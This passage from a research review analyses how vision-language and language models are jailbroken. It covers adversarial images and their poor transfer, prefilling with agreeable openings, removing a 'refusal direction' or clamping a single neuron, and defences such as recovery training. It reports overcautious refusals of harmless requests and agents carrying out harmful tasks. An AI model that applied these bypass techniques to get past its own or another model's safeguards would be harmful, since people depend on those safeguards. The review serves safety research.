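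$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens that come before token $k$. Only the first term concerns how the model begins. In every other term, part of the sentence is already there, and the model only has to predict what comes next. When the sentence is hateful, most of the optimization therefore rewards the image for helping the model continue hateful text that someone else has started. It gets very little reward for making the model start. But a model that is about to refuse has to be made to start.

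To see how much models do this without any attack, Kim and colleagues gave InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 (a later version of LLaVA, built on Vicuna) an ordinary image and a prefix, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer. The prefixes came from RealToxicityPrompts, which scores each one for toxicity. Almost none of the continuations were harmful after the mildest prefixes, compared with about 20% (averaged over three automatic judges) after the most toxic ones.

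The models thus had some tendency to produce toxic continuations, which an image could strengthen. But about 80% of continuations were harmless even after the most toxic prefixes. An image that makes most outputs toxic would have to strengthen this tendency greatly, and the experiment doesn't show that the image works this way.

Kim and colleagues then tested the images themselves. If an image mainly helps the model continue toxic text, it should work worse on requests that contain none. They counted a text as openly toxic if Detoxify, another classifier of toxic language, scored it at least 0.5 in any category. 75% of Qi and colleagues' training sentences were openly toxic, as were 71.4% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The share was between 1.5% and 4% in four standard sets of harmful requests, because a request for help with a crime can be polite.

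The next table shows attack success rates in percent, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest possible score for harm. Kim and colleagues made the "continuation image" from Qi and colleagues' 66 sentences. They trained their own alternative, the "mismatch image", to make the model produce toxic words after harmless ones.

| Test set | Openly toxic requests | InstructBLIP: ordinary / continuation / mismatch image | LLaVA-1.5: ordinary / continuation / mismatch image |
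|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.5% | 14.3 / 48.3 / 76.4 | 9.2 / 15.9 / 47.5 |
| HarmBench | 1.5% | 22.2 / 39.3 / 68.3 | 22.3 / 28.3 / 51.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 34.7 / 43.9 / 53.1 | 12.0 / 20.8 / 55.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 4.0% | 15.0 / 40.0 / 68.3 | 16.0 / 25.3 / 41.3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 71.4% | 24.0 / 43.6 / 56.4 | 27.9 / 53.4 / 59.2 |

The results on LLaVA-1.5 match what Kim and colleagues predict. The continuation image added about 25 points on RealToxicityPrompts but only 6 to 9 points on the other four sets. It seems mostly to have amplified toxicity already in the prompt.

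The prediction fails on InstructBLIP. The continuation image added 20 points on RealToxicityPrompts, but 34 on AdvBench and 25 on JailbreakBench, where almost no request is openly toxic. Something in this image made the model comply with politely worded harmful requests.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe a sharp drop for both models, probably because of the measure they chose. They illustrate the drop with Detoxify scores, which respond to abusive language. A calm explanation of how to commit fraud is harmful but not abusive, so Detoxify would miss it. With the continuation image, Detoxify flagged only 7.8% of InstructBLIP's answers to AdvBench requests, while GPT-4o rated 48.3% as fully harmful. The ratings also differ with an ordinary image. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 62.1% of InstructBLIP's answers to AdvBench as unsafe in that case. If that is right, the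 model already refused so little that the experiment is weaker evidence about defeating refusal than it appears from the table.

The amplification account therefore explains the LLaVA-1.5 results well but only partly explains those for InstructBLIP. It also doesn't explain why Qi and colleagues' images increased compliance with disinformation instructions, unless those instructions were themselves openly toxic.

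### Does the mismatch image carry harmfulness?

The mismatch image had a higher success rate than the continuation image on every test set and both models. On LLaVA-1.5, its advantage was largest where the requests were polite, at 32 points on AdvBench and 34 on StrongREJECT, compared with about 6 on RealToxicityPrompts. The mismatch image was partly trained on the 66 hateful sentences, so these figures reflect both kinds of training.

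The image also led the models to produce a lot of abuse that the requests did not call for. On InstructBLIP, Detoxify flagged 44.3% of the answers to AdvBench requests, compared with 0.6% for an ordinary image. On LLaVA-1.5, the figure rose from zero to 12.7%. This is consistent with the image carrying a general harmfulness, but it is weak evidence, because Kim and colleagues had trained the image to bring out toxic words. As they gave this training more weight, InstructBLIP's answers became more obscene and less fluent.

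The help with crimes is harder to explain this way, because the image's training included no answers to such requests. The image may carry a general harmfulness that takes whatever form the request suggests. Or it may make what the model writes depend less on what it has read, since the image was trained to make the model produce words that do not fit what came before. A model has to take account of a harmful request to refuse it, so weakening this dependence would make refusals less likely even if the training words were not toxic.

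The sample answers that Kim and colleagues print mostly keep to the subject of the request, which counts against a literal reading of the second explanation. A model that ignored what it had read would also ignore the request. Kim and colleagues chose these samples as examples of successful attacks, so they can't show how often the model strayed from the subject, but they do show that the link can remain strong enough for a relevant answer. The image might still weaken the link selectively, for instance at the start of the answer, which usually determines whether the model refuses or complies.

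An experiment could separate the two explanations by training another image to produce harmless words that don't fit, such as the names of vegetables in the middle of a sentence about clean air. If that image weakened refusals as much as the toxic one, breaking the link would be enough to weaken them. If it left refusals intact, the toxicity of the words would matter.

Kim and colleagues' tests with image compression offer some indirect evidence. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, including part of an adversarial pattern. On LLaVA-1.5, light compression cut the share of abusive answers to AdvBench requests from 12.7% to 0.1%. The share of answers that Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe fell less, from 58.6% to 39.7%, compared with 16.9% for an ordinary image. Compression therefore removed nearly all of the abusive language but only about half of the image's effect on compliance.

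This suggests that the toxic language and the weakened refusal are at least partly separate effects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a harmful state might be strong enough to make the model answer but too weak to make it use toxic language. The two effects were also harder to separate on InstructBLIP, where light compression changed neither very much and heavier compression removed most of both.

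Kim and colleagues could easily have added a more direct test. JailbreakBench pairs its harmful requests with harmless ones, but they used only the harmful ones. Running the mismatch image with the harmless requests would have shown whether it makes a model give harmful answers even when nobody asks for them.

### Transfer between models

A universal adversarial image may still work only on the model it was made for. If these images contain harmfulness the way a photograph of a dog contains a dog, they should affect most models that can process images.

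Qi and colleagues tested each image on models other than the one it was made for and reported that toxicity rose consistently. Their summary gives only the most effective of four images for each pair of models, and the full results are less consistent. Between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share the Vicuna language model, all eight combinations of image and target model raised the share of toxic outputs, in the best case from 34.2% to 57.5%. Between LLaVA and either of the other two, seven of the sixteen combinations gave less toxic output than no attack. Kim and colleagues' mismatch image shows a similar pattern. An image made for InstructBLIP succeeded on 61.2% of AdvBench requests with MiniGPT-4 and on 14.8% with LLaVA.

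Schaeffer and colleagues studied transfer on a much larger scale, with more than 40 models, 18 of which they built themselves. Unlike Qi and colleagues, they optimized their images to elicit useful answers to harmful requests, using pairs of such requests and answers. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, then scored how harmful and how helpful the resulting answers were, so a model that merely became abusive would not have scored well.

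Every image worked on the model it was made for, including on new requests. No image made for a single model worked on any other model in the main comparison, even when the two models shared a language model or a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimized single images against eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group, and succeeding on eight took about as long as succeeding on one.

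Models whose language component had safety training were jailbroken about as quickly as models without it. If the image worked mainly by defeating refusal, one would expect the safety-trained models to take longer to jailbreak. But Schaeffer and colleagues note that adding vision to a language model can damage its safety training, so the two groups may have differed less in safety than it appears.

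Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. Three models started from the same weights as the attacked model and trained on the same data plus some more. The attack raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training also weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, which scored about 30% without an attack. When they made one image to attack eight near-copies of a target together, it usually worked almost perfectly on the target too.

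These results conflict with some earlier claims of transfer, including one by Niu and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that scoring explains part of the difference, since Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues removed the image from one of the published examples of successful transfer, the model gave almost the same harmful answer. They claim only that serious efforts mostly failed to achieve transfer, not that it is impossible. More recently, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a single image that works across both requests and models.

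### What poor transfer says about a carried meaning

The earlier images transferred poorly, so their effect depended on the model that processed them. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, in which harmfulness is a property of the image that any model can detect. Similarly, the universal perturbations for image classifiers rarely produced their intended class on other networks.

Poor transfer between models is about as likely under any of the four explanations, so it does little to help choose between them. Carried harmfulness remains possible because each model could have a harmful state but need a different image to reach it. The effects that the rival explanations propose could also depend on the details of one model.

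Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks transfer poorly because there are so many possible images. By their rough count, there are about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ images of the size they used, compared with about $10^{100}$ text suffixes, some of which do transfer. An optimizer can therefore find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight models at once, without using anything the eight have in common. Such an image could contain eight unrelated patterns rather than one meaning that all eight models respond to.

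One of their results also suggests where transfer fails. In these models, a small network called a connector converts the vision encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Schaeffer and colleagues compared two models that started from the same weights. In one, the connector and language model trained together from the beginning, while in the other, the connector trained alone first. Images made for the first model had no effect on the second, and attacking eight near-copies didn't help.

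The language models in that pair had the same origin and presumably classify much the same things as harmful. They probably differed most in how they received images. If so, the two models could still share an internal harmful state, and the image could fail on the second because its connector translates the image differently. Researchers can't determine this from the models' answers alone. They would have to measure whether the images that work on each model produce similar states inside its language model.

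## Answers that begin with a fixed opening

Anyone who runs an open model can write the first words of its answer and let it continue, a technique known as prefilling. These words can be a short phrase of agreement that would fit any request. Such a phrase contains nothing harmful, so if it stops a model from refusing, it must do so without any harmfulness of its own. Kwon found that adding a short agreeable opening cut a small Alibaba model's refusals from all of 100 harmful requests to 3. With the same kind of opening, three other small models refused at most 5% of requests, and a larger Microsoft model that had refused every request refused 15%. Of 48 answers from the Alibaba model that contained no refusal, 45 had harmful content.

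### Safety training and the first few tokens

The usual explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers, which it calls shallow safety alignment. Llama 2 Chat began its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

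To find where in an answer safety training has its effect, they compared each safety-trained model with its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, both models give every possible next token $v$ a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

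The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the base model instead gives them 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.01.

Qi and colleagues measured this divergence at each token of harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 had written to the 330 instructions. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as its base model would.

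A model that would readily continue a harmful answer can still pass ordinary safety tests, because Kim and colleagues' distinction between starting a harmful text and continuing one applies here too. If training makes the start of the answer almost impossible, the whole answer is almost impossible too, unless prefilling supplies the start.

Training gives the model little reason to change how it would continue an answer that has begun to comply. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces, so a model that always opens with a refusal never receives a penalty for what it would have written after a compliant opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they affect every later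 prediction. Similarly, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives mathematically that if the first training step barely changes the predictions at late positions, the following steps barely change them either.

However, the divergence only describes predicted words, so it doesn't measure what the model has recognized. A model could recognize at the fiftieth token that it is helping with a crime and still predict the same fifty-first token as its base model.

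### Refusing openings

If the opening matters this much, a refusing one should make even a model without safety training safer. Qi and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Without a fixed opening, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. With one of five refusing openings, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. "I apologize, but I cannot" was the most effective opening for both.

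These models had no safety training that the opening could reactivate, but they were trained on a lot of text in which an apology and a "cannot" are followed by an explanation rather than instructions. Continuing the opening as such text usually continues is enough to explain the result, and the same reasoning applies to an agreeable opening.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tried refusing openings on agents, models that carry out tasks by browsing the web or running code. Training on harmless tasks had made these agents better at their work and more willing to do harmful jobs. Hahm and colleagues then began every answer of a Llama-3.1-8B agent with "I can't":

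| | No opening | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful web tasks refused | 0.0% | 100% |
| Harmful coding tasks refused | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Harmful coding tasks carried out | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Harmless web tasks completed | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Harmless coding tasks completed | 84.3% | 46.8% |

The phrase pushed the agent toward refusing whatever the task was, the opposite of pushing it to comply. But in the coding tests, the agent often began with "I can't" and then did the harmful task anyway.

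Hahm and colleagues next searched automatically for openings that kept harmless performance high. Across three open models, the openings they selected raised refusal of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 points for web tasks and 44.6 points for coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points in each. Each agent received one opening for all its tasks, so the opening can't have indicated which tasks to refuse. The agents must still have been able to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, even though they had been carrying out both. One web agent refused far more often when the opening was placed in its answer (79.4%) than when text optimized in the same way was placed at the end of the user's prompt (14.3%).

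### Training models to recover

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose is to train models to refuse after a bad start. Each training example joins a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks in at that point. In half of the cases $k$ is zero, and in the rest it is anywhere from 1 to 100. The training minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

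where the second term keeps the model's answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$ as they were. They applied this to Llama 2 Chat with only 256 harmful examples.

| Attack on Llama 2 Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, same instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

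In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers that the judge preferred fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The supplied tokens in this test came from real harmful answers, so unlike a bare phrase of agreement, they could carry a topic and some harm. Even so, most of the damage occurred within the first five tokens.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on four models and compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same data. On Llama-3-8B, prefilling succeeded 82.7% of the time after ordinary training and 3.0% after recovery training. Conversation scores fell on all four models, but by about as much after either kind of training, so the recovery examples themselves seem to cause little of the drop. They may even reduce mistaken refusals, since the Llama model refused 20.0% of harmless prompts after recovery training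 and 39.5% after ordinary training.

The protection weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues began a Gemma 2 model's answers with 500 tokens of harmful text. With recovery training, the model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. Without it, the model refused at most 1.3% of the time. More recent training methods aim to extend the protection further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how much less likely a safety-trained model makes each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction in log probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0, or from a factor of roughly 27 to roughly 8,000. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before it commits to a decision, and training has the greatest effect around that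 decision. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so this method moves the point of commitment without removing it.

Qi and colleagues suggest that optimized suffixes exploit the same weakness as prefilling, because attackers usually optimize them to make an agreeable opening likely. But recovery training is less effective against suffixes than against prefilling, which suggests that suffixes also work in some other way. On Llama 2 Chat, the training only halved their success on the first set of instructions, and on Xie and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B, a suffix attack still succeeded half the time.

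After recovery training, removing the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B still produced harmful answers 77.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues also trained the model to refuse while they removed that direction at random points, without using any harmful openings. Removing the direction then never succeeded, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time. If prefilling worked only by lowering the refusal signal, the second kind of training should have given some protection against it. This counts against the simplest version of the suppressed-refusal explanation, although a model may learn to recover only from the exact disturbance used in training.

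### Models that don't write from left to right

Most language models write an answer from first word to last, so it is hard to tell whether an opening has a strong effect because it comes first in the text or because it is fixed first. In diffusion language models, the order in which words are fixed can differ from their order in the text. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts a word for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other blanks for later, so it may fix a word in the middle of the answer before the first one.

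Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, placed a phrase in a 128-token answer before the model filled in the rest, and varied the phrase's position. The agreeable phrase introduced a list of steps but named no topic. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | One eighth in | One quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
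|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained, agreeing | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, safety-trained, agreeing | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA, base, refusing | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream, base, refusing | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

A phrase that the model can't revise affects the whole answer, including the part before it. Wang and colleagues conclude that commitments made early in generation matter wherever they appear in the answer. This describes LLaDA well, but on Dream an agreeing phrase in the second half of the answer added only about three points, so the effect on that model depends largely on position.

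Unsafe answers became less common when Wang and colleagues made the base models fix a predicted "sorry" or "can't" during the first few steps, but doing so after about the eighth step made little difference.

Wang and colleagues also looked for refusal words among the models' leading predictions while the models were producing unsafe answers. Such words appeared at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, but the models fixed them in the text in only 4.1% and 2.0%. This suggests that refusal words remain likely during unsafe answers but usually lose out to other words. The 96% for Dream may be too high, however, because its list of refusal words includes "really" and "information". The researchers had removed words that were common in answers to harmless coding problems, but ordinary words can easily be rare in such answers and so stay on the list.

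### Current reasoning models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more room to reconsider. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open models, including large reasoning models, mostly on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Across six recent large models and configurations, openings that agreed in generic terms succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, and openings that agreed and named the topic succeeded on 47.1%.

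A topic-free opening therefore seems much weaker on these models than on Kwon's small ones, though the scoring was also stricter. Struppek and colleagues counted an answer only if two judges found it harmful and one of them also rated it highly useful. But they allowed five tries per request, and some of the models occasionally comply without any opening, so the phrase doesn't account for all of the 19.6%. The higher rate for openings that name the topic is not evidence of an intent-free shift, because these openings restate the harmful goal.

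An attacker with a wide choice of openings could still get a harmful answer to nearly every request from most of the models. Several reasoning models wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, so the opening had not disabled refusal for the rest of the response. OpenAI's gpt-oss was harder to mislead through its reasoning, where the openings worked on only 25% of requests. It usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused.

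Developers can also train reasoning models so that the effects last beyond the opening words. In *SAVeR²* (2026), the trained model diverges strongly from the base model on harmful requests, throughout both the reasoning and the answer, but diverges little on general requests.

### What the opening changes

These results are consistent with the request supplying the harmful goal and the opening making the model more likely to continue with an answer. None of them requires the opening to carry harmfulness of its own. Kwon showed how strongly the answer's content depends on the text around the agreement by giving the small Alibaba model an opening that agreed to write a poem. The model almost never refused, but it never gave harmful instructions, whereas it gave them 47% of the time with the ordinary agreeable opening.

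The opening may not need to agree to the request. Refusals were also rare when Kwon began the answers to harmful requests with a promise of a fun fact, which neither agrees nor refuses. The apparent pull toward answering may be partly due to the answer having already passed the point where the model normally refuses.

A comparison with base models helps distinguish this effect from suppressed refusal. Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the supplied opening. In the safety-trained model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, whereas refusals were 1% when the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was cut. In the base model, which had no safety training, the same cut reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the control cut left it at 64%. The opening sustained the harmful answer in both models, so it must do more than suppress refusal.

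Struppek and colleagues' results on base models suggest the same conclusion. The most effective opening raised one Alibaba base model's success rate from 33.5% to 89.4%. Base models often fail to answer a question properly, so some of that gain may come from keeping the model on task.

Safety training still made some difference in Kwon's experiment. When the cut weakened the harmful continuation, the safety-trained model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. The request also made a difference when the opening was less committal. With such an opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those that a probe scored as more harmful. With so few requests this is moderate evidence at best, but it suggests that the model's assessment of harm counteracts the effect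 of the opening, and that a stronger opening overrides that assessment.

None of this establishes that the model keeps registering the harm once it starts to answer. The harm reading at the end of the request can't show this, because the opening leaves that reading unchanged. In experiments by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of supplied harmful text. When the researchers inserted, partway through the response, the template tokens that normally introduce an answer, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. They could also read harm from the internal state at such tokens in open models. The information needed to refuse was evidently still available, but the inserted tokens may have prompted a fresh assessment of the text, so the model may not have been registering the harm while it wrote.

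## Removing the refusal direction

A fixed opening weakens refusal by changing the text the model continues. Arditi and colleagues instead changed the model itself, removing one direction from the residual stream of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Each candidate for the refusal direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at one layer and one template token. The chosen candidate was the one whose removal most reduced refusal on other harmful instructions, among those that met two conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged.

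They then removed the chosen direction at every layer and every token, so nothing along it remained in the residual stream. A single edit to the weights has the same effect. If $v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream becomes

$$W' = W - v v^{\top} W$$

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they largely stopped refusing after the refusal direction was removed. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The edited model could still write a refusal phrase when asked to repeat one, so the edit didn't just block those phrases.

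Adding the direction made Google's Gemma 7B refuse harmless requests. Asked for three benefits of yoga, it normally listed benefits such as improved flexibility and reduced back pain. With the direction added, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused a request to list some verbs, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical.

Removing the refusal direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. The table gives scores before and after removal for the largest model in each family. MMLU covers many academic subjects, ARC school science, and GSM8K school mathematics, while TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

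| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

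Qwen 7B was the clearest exception among the smaller models, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points on all 13 models. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, and a good answer has to challenge what the question assumes. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited model suggested motives for the secrecy.

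### The system prompt on Llama 2

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, and Llama 2's default one includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without this prompt and 22.6% with it. For the edited 70-billion-parameter version, the prompt reduced the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%.

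The edited model can't represent the refusal direction, so the prompt must prevent harmful answers in some other way. Removing the direction from Llama 2 therefore disables its default refusals, but other things can still stop it from helping. Some of the remaining failures to produce a harmful answer may not be refusals, because this test measured only whether an answer was harmful.

The prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the effect. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B, it still answered 75.5% of the requests harmfully, compared with 79.2% under its own minimal prompt. They suggest that Llama 2 may be more responsive to system prompts.

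### Why universality is weak evidence

The edit is the same for every request, and because it only removes the refusal direction, it adds no topic or harmful content. Yet the edited models wrote a defamatory article, a blackmail message and much else that users asked for. The request and the model's own knowledge were enough to supply the details.

An adversarial input that switched off refusal would work across many topics without carrying harmfulness, so success across topics is not by itself evidence that an input carries harmfulness.

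The edited models also didn't seem to be in a generally harmful state. On a random sample of harmless instructions, the edited Llama 3 8B gave almost the same answers as the original, including an ordinary list of foods native to Mexico. The edited models sometimes gave harmless answers even to harmful requests. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round. The edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with roughly a recipe for a bath bomb.

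Adversarial inputs may not work this way. Removing the direction changes every layer and token directly, whereas an image or suffix can affect the rest of the conversation only through attention. Arditi and colleagues did find one suffix that weakened the signal along this direction, but an input could do that and also have other effects. Qi and colleagues' image, for example, made models more abusive as well as more compliant.

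### Does the direction stand for refusal or harm?

Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent harm or danger. The yoga example fits this reading, since the model justified its refusal by describing yoga as dangerous. If the direction does represent harm, removing it is closer to suppressing the model's recognition of harm than to suppressing refusal itself.

Base models provide further evidence for this reading. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from each of four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base model. Harmful instructions scored high on it and harmless ones low, much as in the chat models. Base models don't refuse harmful requests by default, so the direction can't represent a decision to refuse in them. Safety training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed.

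But removing the direction doesn't erase all of the model's information about harm. Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should accept. It rejected the same three as the original model, including one for a violent manifesto, though the reasons it gave made little sense. This is only one example, and the model may have been repeating what it had learned to say about itself.

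Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found the same ambiguity with a single neuron. A neuron here is one number inside the small network that each layer applies to each token. In each of seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, they held one neuron at a fixed value throughout the conversation. The models then answered an average of 91.7% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 93.1% when the researchers removed the whole refusal direction.

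Holding the neuron fixed lowered MMLU scores by an average of 8.8 points. Scaling the change to how active the neuron was on each prompt reduced the loss to 0.6 points and barely lowered the success rate. A neuron that can disable refusal isn't necessarily where refusal is located, because other parts of the model may be just as necessary. The method also pushes the neuron away from its usual value on harmful prompts, so it might promote answering as well as remove refusal.

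The neuron appears to respond to meaning as well as to particular words. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was active after a question about how to murder someone, but not after one about where to find a murder of crows. Kazemi and colleagues also examined four Qwen3 base models, which had not yet had safety training, and found that the neuron largely separated harmful from harmless prompts. In three of these models it was active on the harmful words, whereas in the chat versions it was active at the template tokens just before the answer. Safety training may therefore have changed when the neuron is active more than what it responds to.

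In a separate experiment, Kazemi and colleagues increased the activity of a different neuron, one associated with suicide. Models of three sizes then brought up suicide in their answers to innocent prompts. The carried-harmfulness hypothesis predicts this kind of unrequested harm, although the harm here was limited to one topic. An internal state can therefore make a model produce harmful content without a harmful request, and its effect on innocent prompts looks quite different from the effect of removing the refusal direction.

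### Features for harm and for refusal

A single direction may mix several signals. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to separate them by rewriting the residual stream as a sum of many possible features:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is what the features don't capture. Only a few features are active at once, which often makes them easier to interpret than neurons.

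In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for features that affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They called these "refusal features", and called the features specific to some categories "harm features".

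Suppressing the refusal features produced many more harmful answers than suppressing the harm features. But suppressing the harm features also weakened the refusal features, by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features weakened them by only 5% and 19%. This suggests that recognizing a particular kind of harm helps activate a more general refusal mechanism.

The labels are the weak point, because a feature shared by all seven categories could represent either refusal or harmfulness in general. Yeo and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that descriptions of the shared features in Llama include concepts such as compliance and approval. But they started only from features close to the refusal direction, so they may have missed other features related to harm.

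The next test used harmful requests reworded to look innocent. When the rewording succeeded on Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active than on an openly harmful version of the request, but the harm features were only 10% less active. On Gemma, the refusal features were 73% less active and the harm features 49% less. The rewording seems to have mainly suppressed refusal on Llama, while on Gemma it seems to have hidden some of the harm as well.

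### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for several refusal directions. They searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging over prompts, rewarding those that controlled refusal and left answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than removing the direction found by the usual method. Some of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from an imprecise estimate of the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

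They also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Starting from $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$, they considered every combination with no negative weights:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}, \quad\text{excluding the zero vector}$$

Such a region is called a cone. Cones of up to five dimensions were found in all the models tested, although more of the directions in a cone worked poorly as its number of dimensions grew.

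Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues showed that removing one could weaken another in later layers. They therefore searched for directions whose removal barely affected one another, and found several that still controlled refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together worked better than removing the usual one, which is good evidence that they don't all have the same function. But Wollschläger and colleagues produced the example answers for their search by adding or removing the usual direction, and they acknowledge that using the same examples throughout may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

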